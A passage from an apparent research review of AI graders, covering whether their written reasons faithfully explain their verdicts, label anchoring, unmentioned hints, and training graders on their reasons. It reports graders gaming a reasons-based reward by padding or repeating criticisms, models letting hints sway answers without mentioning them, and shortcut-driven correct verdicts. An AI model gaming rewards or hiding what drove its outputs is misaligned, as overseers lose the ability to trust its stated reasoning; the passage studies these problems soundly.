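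It isn't clear that the labels caused this apparently large improvement. Under the ordinary prompt, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons with the true labels and in all 1,000 with the labels swapped. If they had been following the labels, swapping them should have reversed their choices. Yet Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction, and Zephyr changed 82%. If both results come from the same pairs, these graders may have been reacting to being corrected, whatever the new labels were. The study has no control in which the grader reconsiders with the labels unchanged.

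The protocol also had few preferences to reverse, because without labels it produced ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, while the ordinary prompt produced none. Ties were usually the right answer here, but whole-number scores for two near-identical texts will often add up to the same total anyway. The grader also couldn't revise its notes after the correction, so part of the stability comes from the procedure. The results provide little evidence of how the protocol would handle summaries that differ in quality.

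The comparison with the criteria prompt is better evidence for the evidence-first protocol. Under the criteria prompt, graders called 71% to 84% of pairs ties when the pairs were unlabeled, but only 8% to 22% when the true labels were shown. Under the evidence-first protocol, ties stayed above 82%. It is still unclear whether the quotations, the separate steps or the adding up of scores caused this difference.

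Two of the study's measures are hard to trust. One is a ratio that is supposed to show how far the labels influenced verdicts:

$$\text{label anchoring} = \frac{D}{D + O + T}$$

Here $D$ is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary favored by the label, $O$ is the increase for the other summary, and $T$ is the increase in ties. Any decrease counts as zero. The ratio measures the direction of the movement but not its size. With true labels and the evidence-first protocol, Qwen's verdicts moved 1 point towards the favored summary and 0.3 points towards the other, which gives 0.77. Under the ordinary prompt, they moved 29 points towards the favored summary, which gives 1.00. The ratio therefore makes the 1-point shift look about three quarters as bad as the 29-point shift.

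The ratio can also hide a large shift completely. Under the ordinary prompt with swapped labels, the share of verdicts for summary 1 was 26 to 49 points higher than in the unlabeled condition, yet the ratio was about 0, which looks ideal. The formula did not count the increase because the swapped labels were supposed to favor summary 2.

The other doubtful measure is explanation drift, which compares explanations written with and without labels when the verdict stays the same. It uses cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts' numerical representations point in the same direction, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite):

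$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{2}$$

Tapwal and colleagues report average drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81, which would require cosines of −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries should be at least somewhat similar, which would put the drift below 0.5. When the researchers padded a summary or made it sound more confident, the drift was 0.08 to 0.28, which is believable. The higher values may come from a mistake or a different formula, so they are poor evidence that the graders rewrote their explanations.

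The paper reports no confidence intervals, and all five models are small and old. The protocol is worth testing on stronger graders, but the drop from about 80% to about 14% is not a reliable measure of how much more faithful it would make their reasons.

### Editing the reasons

The simplest way to test whether reasons influence a verdict is to cut them short. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for this test, which Lanham and colleagues proposed. If $x$ is the input, $v$ the verdict and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the steps of the rationale, the effect of step $i$ and everything after it is

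$$s_i = \log P(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log P(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Suppose the warfarin grader gives "false" a probability of 0.9 after its full explanation, but only 0.6 if the explanation stops before the sentence about bleeding. The score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A score of 0 would mean that the explanation from that sentence onward made no difference to the probability.

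A low score doesn't prove that the grader's reasons had no effect on its verdict, because the verdict may have been obvious from the reply alone. A high score can also mislead because, as *CRoS* (2026) points out, cutting a rationale removes information as well as reasoning. Models trained to do well on such tests tended to put less useful information in their reasoning, which can leave the final answer closer to a guess that changes easily wherever the text is cut.

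Replacing the reasons is more informative, but a search found no such experiment on an ordinary grader marking another model's answers. The closest is *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), a fact-checking study that used LLaDA-8B to classify 500 claims as supported or refuted by evidence. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which can fill in its output in any order, so Devasier could fix the verdict and have the model write the justification, or fix the justification and have the model produce the verdict.

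When Devasier imposed a wrong verdict, the model's justification supported it in 56% of cases, mostly through faulty logic or invented facts. In the other 44%, the justification supported the correct verdict instead, so a check for contradictions would have caught fewer than half of these imposed errors.

Devasier then gave the model those same justifications, hid words that gave away the verdict, such as "true", and let it choose the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it was given human-written justifications and 86% to 89% when it wrote everything itself. The verdict clearly depended on the justification, though not completely. Only 44% of the model's justifications supported the correct verdict, so if the test used all of them, the model must sometimes have chosen the correct verdict despite a justification that didn't support it.

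By default, LLaDA settled on a verdict within its first few steps, even when told to justify it first. When Devasier held back the verdict until 90% of the justification was written, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. So a justification can come after the model has chosen a verdict and still change it. Most graders, unlike LLaDA, write from left to right, so they may behave differently.

Researchers can also intervene without changing any text. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activations of 41 open graders as they ran. Edits could typically change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the model's layers, but the researchers couldn't read the verdict directly until about 91%. They also located internal pathways that carry the influence of an answer's position and length. They didn't examine written reasons, but the same method might expose biases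 that a rationale leaves out.

### Removing the stated fault

Another test is to fix the flaw the grader cites and grade the reply again. If the grader's stated reason for failing the warfarin reply is that it never mentions bleeding, adding a clear bleeding warning should change the verdict from "false" to "true".

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record to remove the stated reasons and asked for a new decision. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the model and prompting method. Explicitly asking one system to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%.

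A clinician checked a sample of the edits and judged about 80% of them valid. If that figure applies to the best method, between 56% and 81% of its decisions changed after a valid edit, so at least about a fifth of its rejections stood after the stated reasons no longer applied. The model may have had another objection that it didn't mention, in which case the original reasons were real but incomplete.

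The 2026 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (distinct from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, whose title starts with the same words) tested whether a rubric grader's verdicts follow the rubric. A small model wrote two replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a rubric item and one meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B graded both. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of cases, stayed the same in 44.4% and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some may still have differed less clearly than intended. When verdicts follow the rubric this loosely, a rationale that cites the rubric probably doesn't fully explain the verdict.

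### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers read too much into unmentioned hints. A short explanation can't list everything that affected a model's answer, so leaving out a hint may make it incomplete without making it false. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also classes such omissions as incompleteness.

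Zaman and Srivastava tested models on multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the explanation left out the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then put three dots in place of these explanations. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so at least some of the explanations had influenced the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

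They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the explanation. Let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ the question without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the explanations the model writes in each case:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In an invented case, someone adds a label saying a pharmacist wrote the warfarin reply. Without the label, the grader explains that the reply never mentions bleeding and gives "true" a probability of 0.1. Adding the label but keeping this explanation raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. With the label, the grader instead writes that the reply's general caution covers the risk. Combining that explanation with the unlabeled input gives a probability of 0.6, an indirect effect of 0.5. Most of the label's effect therefore comes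 through the new explanation, even though that explanation never mentions the pharmacist.

For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all three small models they tested, often about as large as the direct ones. This is good evidence that an explanation can help produce the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. But in the warfarin case, someone reading the explanation still wouldn't learn that the label had mattered, which is what an auditor most needs to find out.

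The indirect effect can't explain most of the cases in the label experiments where graders didn't mention the label, either. The prompt listed the choice before the reason, so the written reason came too late to pass the label's influence on to the choice. Incompleteness is still a possible explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question, expecting that if the explanations were merely incomplete, some would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. Even a 90% chance can mean that most explanations omit the hint. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 of them would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who read only one would usually miss it. When the hint was in metadata or a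 pattern of black squares, sampling more explanations barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning it at least once.

The model that detected mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged acknowledged the hint, and it missed 69% of all the explanations that did. The researchers repeated their replacement test on explanations containing no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

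What counts as an acknowledgment is disputed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gives the example of a model that notes a professor suggested B, then adds that its own analysis also led to B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a stricter check counts it only if the model gave the suggestion as a reason for its answer. For hints of this kind, the two methods' results differed by 43.4 percentage points. Using a model-based check, *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged influential hints 69.7% of the time, ranging from 35.5% to 79.4% by type of hint. These rates come from models answering questions, so they may not hold for reasoning models used as graders.

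Other tests don't settle whether the stated reasons produce the verdict. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a standard faithfulness metric gave results in the wrong direction when a hint had changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. The paper also warns that such a change doesn't prove the model chose its answer before reasoning.

Whether a model mentions a hint it followed may depend on how much work the hint takes to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models it tested sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint took some computation to use, most models rarely followed it without mentioning it, probably because they had to write out the working. A grader can use a label such as "expert" or "2025" without working anything out, so labels like these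 are the kind of influence it can most easily leave out of its reasons.

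## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A grader that fails the warfarin reply on the bleeding warning because the reply gives no maximum dose has the right verdict but the wrong reason. The grader's reasons don't contradict its verdict, so researchers compare them with a reference rationale, the reasons that experts or a stronger model gave for the correct verdict.

The comparison covers only the grader's written reasons, so it can't establish what led the grader to its verdict. Here, "right for the wrong reasons" means that the verdict is correct but the stated reasons are wrong.

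### Comparing a rationale with a reference

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and turns to a chatbot. Answer A sympathizes and lists a few tips. Answer B describes the anxiety in clinical terms and tells the person to practice more. The grader correctly picks A, but its reason is that A's bulleted list is easy to scan. According to the reference rationale, A is better because it is kind.

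In the study's main tests, Gemini 3 Pro was the auditor. It identified the decisive factors in the reference rationale, checked whether the grader had explicitly named them, and approved or rejected the grader's rationale. It was told to reject vague remarks ("A is more detailed") and invented faults.

Lai and colleagues define two measures from these decisions. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationales the auditor rejected. The fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that were correct and had an approved rationale. The two are linked:

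$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

For example, the generative reward model RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of answer pairs with experts' preferences and comments. The auditor rejected the reasons for 59.0% of those correct verdicts. Per 1,000 pairs, about 441 of the 747 correct verdicts had unsound reasons and 306 had sound ones, so the fidelity score is 30.6%.

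| Grader | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5, without thinking | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

Accuracy varies by only 4 points across these graders, while fidelity varies by 43 points. A team that compared RRM-32B with Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy alone would find them similar. Thinking made GPT-5 slightly less accurate here but almost halved its spurious correctness.

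### Matching reasons one at a time

A yes-or-no audit gives the same result to a rationale that barely passes and one that finds every fault the experts found. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many of the experts' reasons a rationale matches. The researchers took 1,000 answer pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate "atomic" reasons. Each reason had to be a specific criticism, and each pair had 3 to 7 of them.

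The grader lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. An auditor (Qwen3 Plus in the main test) scores how well the grader covered each human point, from 0 to 1. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one human point. Otherwise a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" might earn credit for three points at once. The resulting measure is called rationale consistency:

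$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $h_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows.

One user wanted ads for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit and a message about playing in advance. The experts preferred answer B, noting that A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the part about playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, identified that A was too long and didn't name the game, and that B also had an omission, so it scored 3 out of 4. The smaller o3-mini praised B for a heading that labeled the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length, and scored 0.

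Over the whole test, o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a grader was right for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The study didn't test whether any grader had hidden goals or was trying to mislead anyone.

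The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. Gemini 3 Pro was among the leaders, yet Lai and colleagues' auditor had approved 94% of its rationales for correct verdicts on pairs from the same dataset. Much of this difference comes from the stricter measure. A rationale that names the decisive fault but misses three smaller ones could pass the yes-or-no audit and score only 0.25 on this measure. The points also include faults in the winning answer, which a grader explaining its choice has little reason to mention. The graders also had to give a fixed number of reasons, and if that number was five, as in the paper's example, a grader could score at most 5/7 on a pair with seven points.

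Scoring one expert's list against another's would help put 0.4 in context. Experts comparing the same two answers often notice different things, so the highest realistic score may be well below 1.

The rankings seem fairly stable. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the auditor barely changed the models' average scores. The order of the models was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with comments from different people (rank correlation 0.85). However, stable averages don't prove that the individual matches are right, since both auditors could be too lenient in the same way.

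### Why it is easy to be right by accident

Models are much less likely to be right for the wrong reasons when they solve mathematics problems than when they choose between answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared the two tasks, using MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and answers from HelpSteer3. Correct mathematical answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, but flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices between answers, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's.

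The paper explains that bad reasoning rarely arrives at the right answer to a mathematics problem because the problem can have an enormous number of possible answers, whereas a comparison has only two.

Suppose a grader finds the real reason in half of all cases, always answers correctly when it does, and otherwise guesses at random. With two options, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. With 1,000 equally likely options, it is right 50.05% of the time, and only about 0.1% of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. A true-or-false rubric item has only two options, so it has the same weakness as a pairwise comparison.

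Guessing doesn't fully explain the correct verdicts that lack an approved rationale. Of every 1,000 verdicts RRM-32B gave on HelpSteer3, about 694 were either wrong or correct without an approved rationale, and 441 of those (64%) were correct. Pure guessing would give about 50%. The grader may have been using shortcuts, such as formatting or length, that often coincide with quality. The auditor may also have rejected some good reasons.

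The measured rates also depend heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%, less than half of the 26% above. One possible cause is that the methods treat extra reasons differently. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's main arguments that match human ones (precision) with the share of human arguments that the grader found (recall). In training, a critique had to score above 0.5 to count as sound. Suppose the experts cite one fatal error, and the grader cites that error and two other serious faults. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it fails. Lai and colleagues' auditor would probably pass it for naming the fatal error. If the 26% figure used the same cutoff, it may include some sound critiques that listed more faults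 than the experts did.

### Problems with the references

Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of Lai and colleagues' reference rationales and judged whether the graders' reasoning matched them. It was also one of the graders, and had the lowest spurious correctness of them all. For HelpSteer3, it wrote each rationale by combining experts' comments. For the other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it saw only which answer was supposed to be better and had to explain why.

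Gemini 3 Pro had to justify some labels it would have disputed, since it disagreed with 37% of the labels when it graded PPE-Preference. If a label reflects one person's arbitrary preference, the reference is only a plausible explanation for it, and a grader that reaches the same verdict for a different reason can fail the audit.

One result suggests that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from being compared with its own writing. Its spurious correctness fell from 5.6% on HelpSteer3 to 1.6% on PPE-Preference, a drop of 71%, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by only 30% to 41%. On RewardBench 2, however, GPT-5's rate fell by as much as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked near the top in the rationale-consistency study, which used human points and a Qwen auditor. Its high rank is therefore probably genuine, but the size of its lead is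 less certain.

Lai and colleagues had people repeat the audit on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. Approving every rationale would have scored about 0.75 if about 60% of them were sound, as Qwen3-14B's overall rate suggests. But the people, like Gemini, were comparing rationales with Gemini's references. They weren't asked whether a rationale that differed from its reference might still be valid.

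An answer can often be preferred for several good reasons. Someone could choose the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker because it is kinder or because its advice is more practical. Lai and colleagues accept that strict matching could penalize other valid reasons, but they argue that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail the audit, so good graders must be converging on the same reasons.

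This reply is only partly convincing. Strong models may write long rationales that cover most plausible reasons, including the one in the reference. They may also have preferences in common with Gemini 3 Pro that experts don't share. A better test would be to show people the rejected rationales without the reference and ask whether each one justifies the verdict.

Lai and colleagues also describe two trends: more capable models have lower spurious correctness, and thinking reduces it. Thinking helped GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model. But turning it on for DeepSeek-V3.2 raised spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, even though accuracy improved. One possible reason is that a model that does its analysis in hidden reasoning writes a shorter visible rationale, which gives the auditor less to match. Larger models aren't reliably better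 either, since GPT-OSS-120B did worse than a 4-billion-parameter thinking model on two of the three benchmarks.

### Training on verdicts alone

Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding correct verdicts and ignoring the rationale. Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way, then trained fresh copies with a reward that also required a sound rationale. The table gives their HelpSteer3 results.

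| Grader | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| Trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% |

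On one benchmark, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone made it right slightly more often, but the share of verdicts that were both correct and well justified fell by 4.4 points. On each of the other two benchmarks, its spurious correctness (correct verdicts with wrong reasons) rose by about 9 points. The smaller model's results changed by at most 2.2 points in either direction. Training on verdicts alone can therefore make a model's reasons worse, though it doesn't always.

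Wang and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained a Qwen3 grader on verdicts alone. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on the HelpSteer3 pairs and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. Before training, about 94% of the grader's reasons cited specific evidence from the answers. Afterward, only 45% did, and the rest were complaints that didn't say where the problem was ("the code has a logical error") or generic remarks about style and detail. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

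If favoring the more detailed response leads to the right choice about as often as careful checking does, both receive about the same reward. Training then does little to preserve the checking, and a shortcut that offers small gains can replace it.

Two papers from November 2026 found that graders' reasons can get worse during training without any sign of it in the reward for correct verdicts. *RightDiff* (2026) compared graders trained with and without a reward for their reasons. Both groups earned similar rewards for their verdicts, but the reasons of the graders trained without that reward matched the reference less and less. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) had graders assess an answer criterion by criterion. When the researchers removed the reward for those assessments, agreement on the criteria collapsed while the reward for correct verdicts kept growing.

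### Rewarding sound reasons

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the rationale as well. Let $z$ be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and let $m$ be 1 if the auditor approves the rationale and 0 if it doesn't. Lai and colleagues use

$$R = z\,m$$

so a correct verdict with bad reasons earns nothing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats sound reasons as a bonus:

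$$R = z\,(1 + \lambda m)$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the bonus. A correct verdict with bad reasons still earns 1, and output in the wrong format earns −1.

Wang and colleagues multiply $z$ by a graded score for the list of reasons, called average precision:

$$R = z \times \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P_k\,I_k$$

In this formula, $h$ is the number of human points, $I_k$ is 1 if the grader's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the grader's first and third reasons match. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. The grader therefore scores higher when it puts the most important reasons first.

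All three papers report better graders. In Lai and colleagues' study, rewarding reasons cut Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 to 29.2%, compared with 46.9% when they rewarded only verdicts. The auditor still rejected more than a quarter of the rationales for correct verdicts, and accuracy was only 0.8 points higher.

Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy more. On JudgeBench, a separate test, their 14-billion-parameter grader's accuracy rose from 70.0% with verdict-only training to 79.1%, and a 30-billion-parameter grader's rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. A grader could learn to write better reasons without using them to reach its verdicts, but these gains suggest that the graders' judgment changed too.

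The gain from rewarding a grader's reasons in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is smaller than reported. The paper reports that its 7-billion-parameter grader averages 64.8% accuracy over seven benchmarks with this reward and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven individual scores for the grader trained with the reward average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points.

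Human-written reasons are also expensive to collect. That paper had them for only about 36,000 of its 164,000 training pairs, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for the rest. They had to keep updating this model as the grader's writing changed, because a frozen version became steadily less accurate.

### How graders game the new reward

A grader can also game a reward for good reasons. When the same researchers rewarded recall, the grader wrote an excessive number of criticisms to match more of the human ones. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began repeating the same criticism, and its rewards for reasons rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then told the auditor to check for repetition first and give any repetitive critique a score of 0.

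How the two parts of the reward are combined also matters. Wang and colleagues tried adding them instead of multiplying them, with 80% of the weight on reasons. The grader trained with addition averaged 85.5% accuracy over two benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for multiplication, but its rationale contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9%. Under addition, a grader can get most of the reward for good reasons even if it picks the wrong answer, whereas under multiplication the whole reward depends on getting both right.

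Generous matching can also reward bad reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer asks how to stop a conversion tool from adding certain imports, and answer A suggests an option called "--no-imports". The experts objected that no such option exists. The trained grader wrote that the option exists but does something else, and the paper counts this as a match. The experts also complained that A's approach would block every import instead of only the unwanted ones. The paper matches this to the grader's remark that A doesn't mention adjusting imports by hand, which is a different point. Given these two matches, the grader's score of 0.75 looks too high.

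### Judging reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that a match with a reference is the wrong test. A rationale can differ from the reference and be valid, or resemble it and rest on false claims. Their method, DeCert, checks three things directly: whether the claims are true and follow from one another, whether they cover the important issues, and whether they are enough to settle the verdict. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall quality is

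$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

Multiplying the scores means that a very low one can't be hidden by two high ones.

The support score uses the worst case for anything the rationale leaves out. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The rationale establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't mention clarity. In the worst case, B is much clearer and the total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1, or −0.1, so the rationale doesn't justify choosing A. If the rationale had also established that the answers were equally clear, the worst case would be 0.3, which would justify choosing A.

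Sun and colleagues generate eight judgments of each pair of answers. When all eight reach the correct verdict, they train the grader to prefer the best-justified judgment to the worst-justified one, provided the gap in quality is big enough. An outcome-only reward would give all eight the same score.

Their Qwen3-8B grader averaged 64.1% over two benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for a version trained on the same data using only verdicts. Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter grader scored 60.7% on the same benchmarks, but it was trained on different data, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

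DeCert still needs something like a reference. To measure coverage, it first has a language model read the question and both answers and list the important issues. That list serves much the same purpose as a reference rationale, and it can be wrong in the same ways.

Models also seem to be poor at recognizing a good critique without help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 hand-labeled critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% of them correctly when it judged them directly, and 92% when it compared their main arguments with human ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. Sun and colleagues split the job into smaller checks, which may well work better than one overall judgment, but 49 cases are enough to suggest that human reasons add a lot.

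### What happened to the policies

A grader's reasons matter even though the policy never sees them, probably because a policy in training produces answers unlike those in the grader's tests. If a grader correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two answers, but does so because of its bullet points, a policy can get the same approval by adding bullet points to a cold answer. Training then makes such answers more common because it reinforces whatever earns reward.

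Lai and colleagues compared two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The difference in the graders' reasons could explain this, but so could their differences in size and training.

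The team then trained the same policy with six Qwen3 graders. The table splits the eight tests into five with checkable answers (mathematics, science, coding and instruction following) and three in which an AI grader judges a conversation.

| Grader used in training | Checkable tests | AI-graded tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
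| 8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the grader trained on reasons produced a better policy than the one trained only on verdicts, by a little over 2 points. The policy did better both on checkable tests and on tests marked by another AI grader. But every policy did worse on the checkable tests than before training, and all of the overall improvement came from the tests marked by an AI grader. Some of that improvement may reflect what graders in general tend to score highly.

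The 8-billion-parameter pair is the best evidence that reasons matter apart from accuracy. The two trained graders were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the one trained on reasons scored 4 to 8 points higher on fidelity. Its policy also scored 2.1 points higher. If that difference is real, accuracy can't easily explain it. Repeated training runs would show how much of it is chance.

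Wang and colleagues also found gains from training a grader on reasons. They trained a policy with each of their 30-billion-parameter graders and tested the policies on Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% with the grader trained on reasons and 62.0% with the verdict-only grader. On difficult general questions, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The grader trained on reasons was also considerably more accurate, which may explain much of the gain.

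*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared two policies head to head. On average over four AI judges, the policy trained with the reason-based grader won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge but less than 6 with two of the others. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

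These results are more encouraging than those from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with rubrics, where the more accurate or consistent grading format didn't always produce the better policy in training.

### Does fidelity predict a good policy?

Lai and colleagues make the stronger claim that a grader's fidelity predicts how well the policy trained with it will perform, while its accuracy hardly does. They report correlations with policy performance of 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. They seem to have calculated these from only seven graders: the six in the policy table and RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed.

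One extreme case can dominate a correlation among seven points, so it is worth recalculating without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, as reported | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Fidelity still does better than accuracy on every benchmark, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Most of the reported gap comes from one grader that had high measured accuracy but gave very bad results when used in training. That grader is a useful warning, but one case can't establish a general rule. With six points, even a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98, so the remaining gaps could easily be due to chance.

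The six graders aren't independent either. All are versions of two Qwen3 models, and two were trained on reference rationales from the same source as those used to measure fidelity. Among the other four, the policies differ only slightly in performance, and fidelity doesn't predict which do better. Verdict-only training lowered the 14-billion-parameter grader's fidelity by 4.4 points on HelpSteer3, yet its policy did 0.3 points better. The same training raised the 8-billion-parameter grader's fidelity by 0.9 points, but its policy did 0.5 points worse. A convincing test would need perhaps 20 or 30 graders from different developers, several training runs with each, and reference reasons written by people.

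## Using contradictions to find wrong verdicts

When a grader's rationale and verdict support different answers, at least one of them is wrong, but it may be the rationale. For example, a reply might lack a required warning about bleeding. A grader that writes "the reply never mentions bleeding" and then outputs "true" wrongly passes it. Another grader might misread the reply, write that it does warn about bleeding, and still output "false", which is the correct verdict. A contradiction is evidence that the verdict is wrong only if contradictions are more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones.

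### The chance that a contradictory verdict is wrong

Bayes' rule turns those two frequencies into the number a team needs. If $W$ means that the verdict is wrong, $R$ that it is right and $C$ that it contradicts its rationale, then

$$P(W \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(C \mid W)\,P(W) + P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

In an invented example, 20% of a grader's verdicts are wrong, and contradictions appear in 15% of the wrong verdicts and 3% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 200 are wrong, and 30 of those are contradictory. Of the 800 right verdicts, 24 are contradictory. Checking for contradictions therefore flags 54 verdicts (5.4%), and 30 of them (56%) are wrong. That error rate is much higher than the overall 20%, but the check misses the other 170 errors. Accuracy among the 946 unflagged verdicts is 82%, compared with 80% overall.

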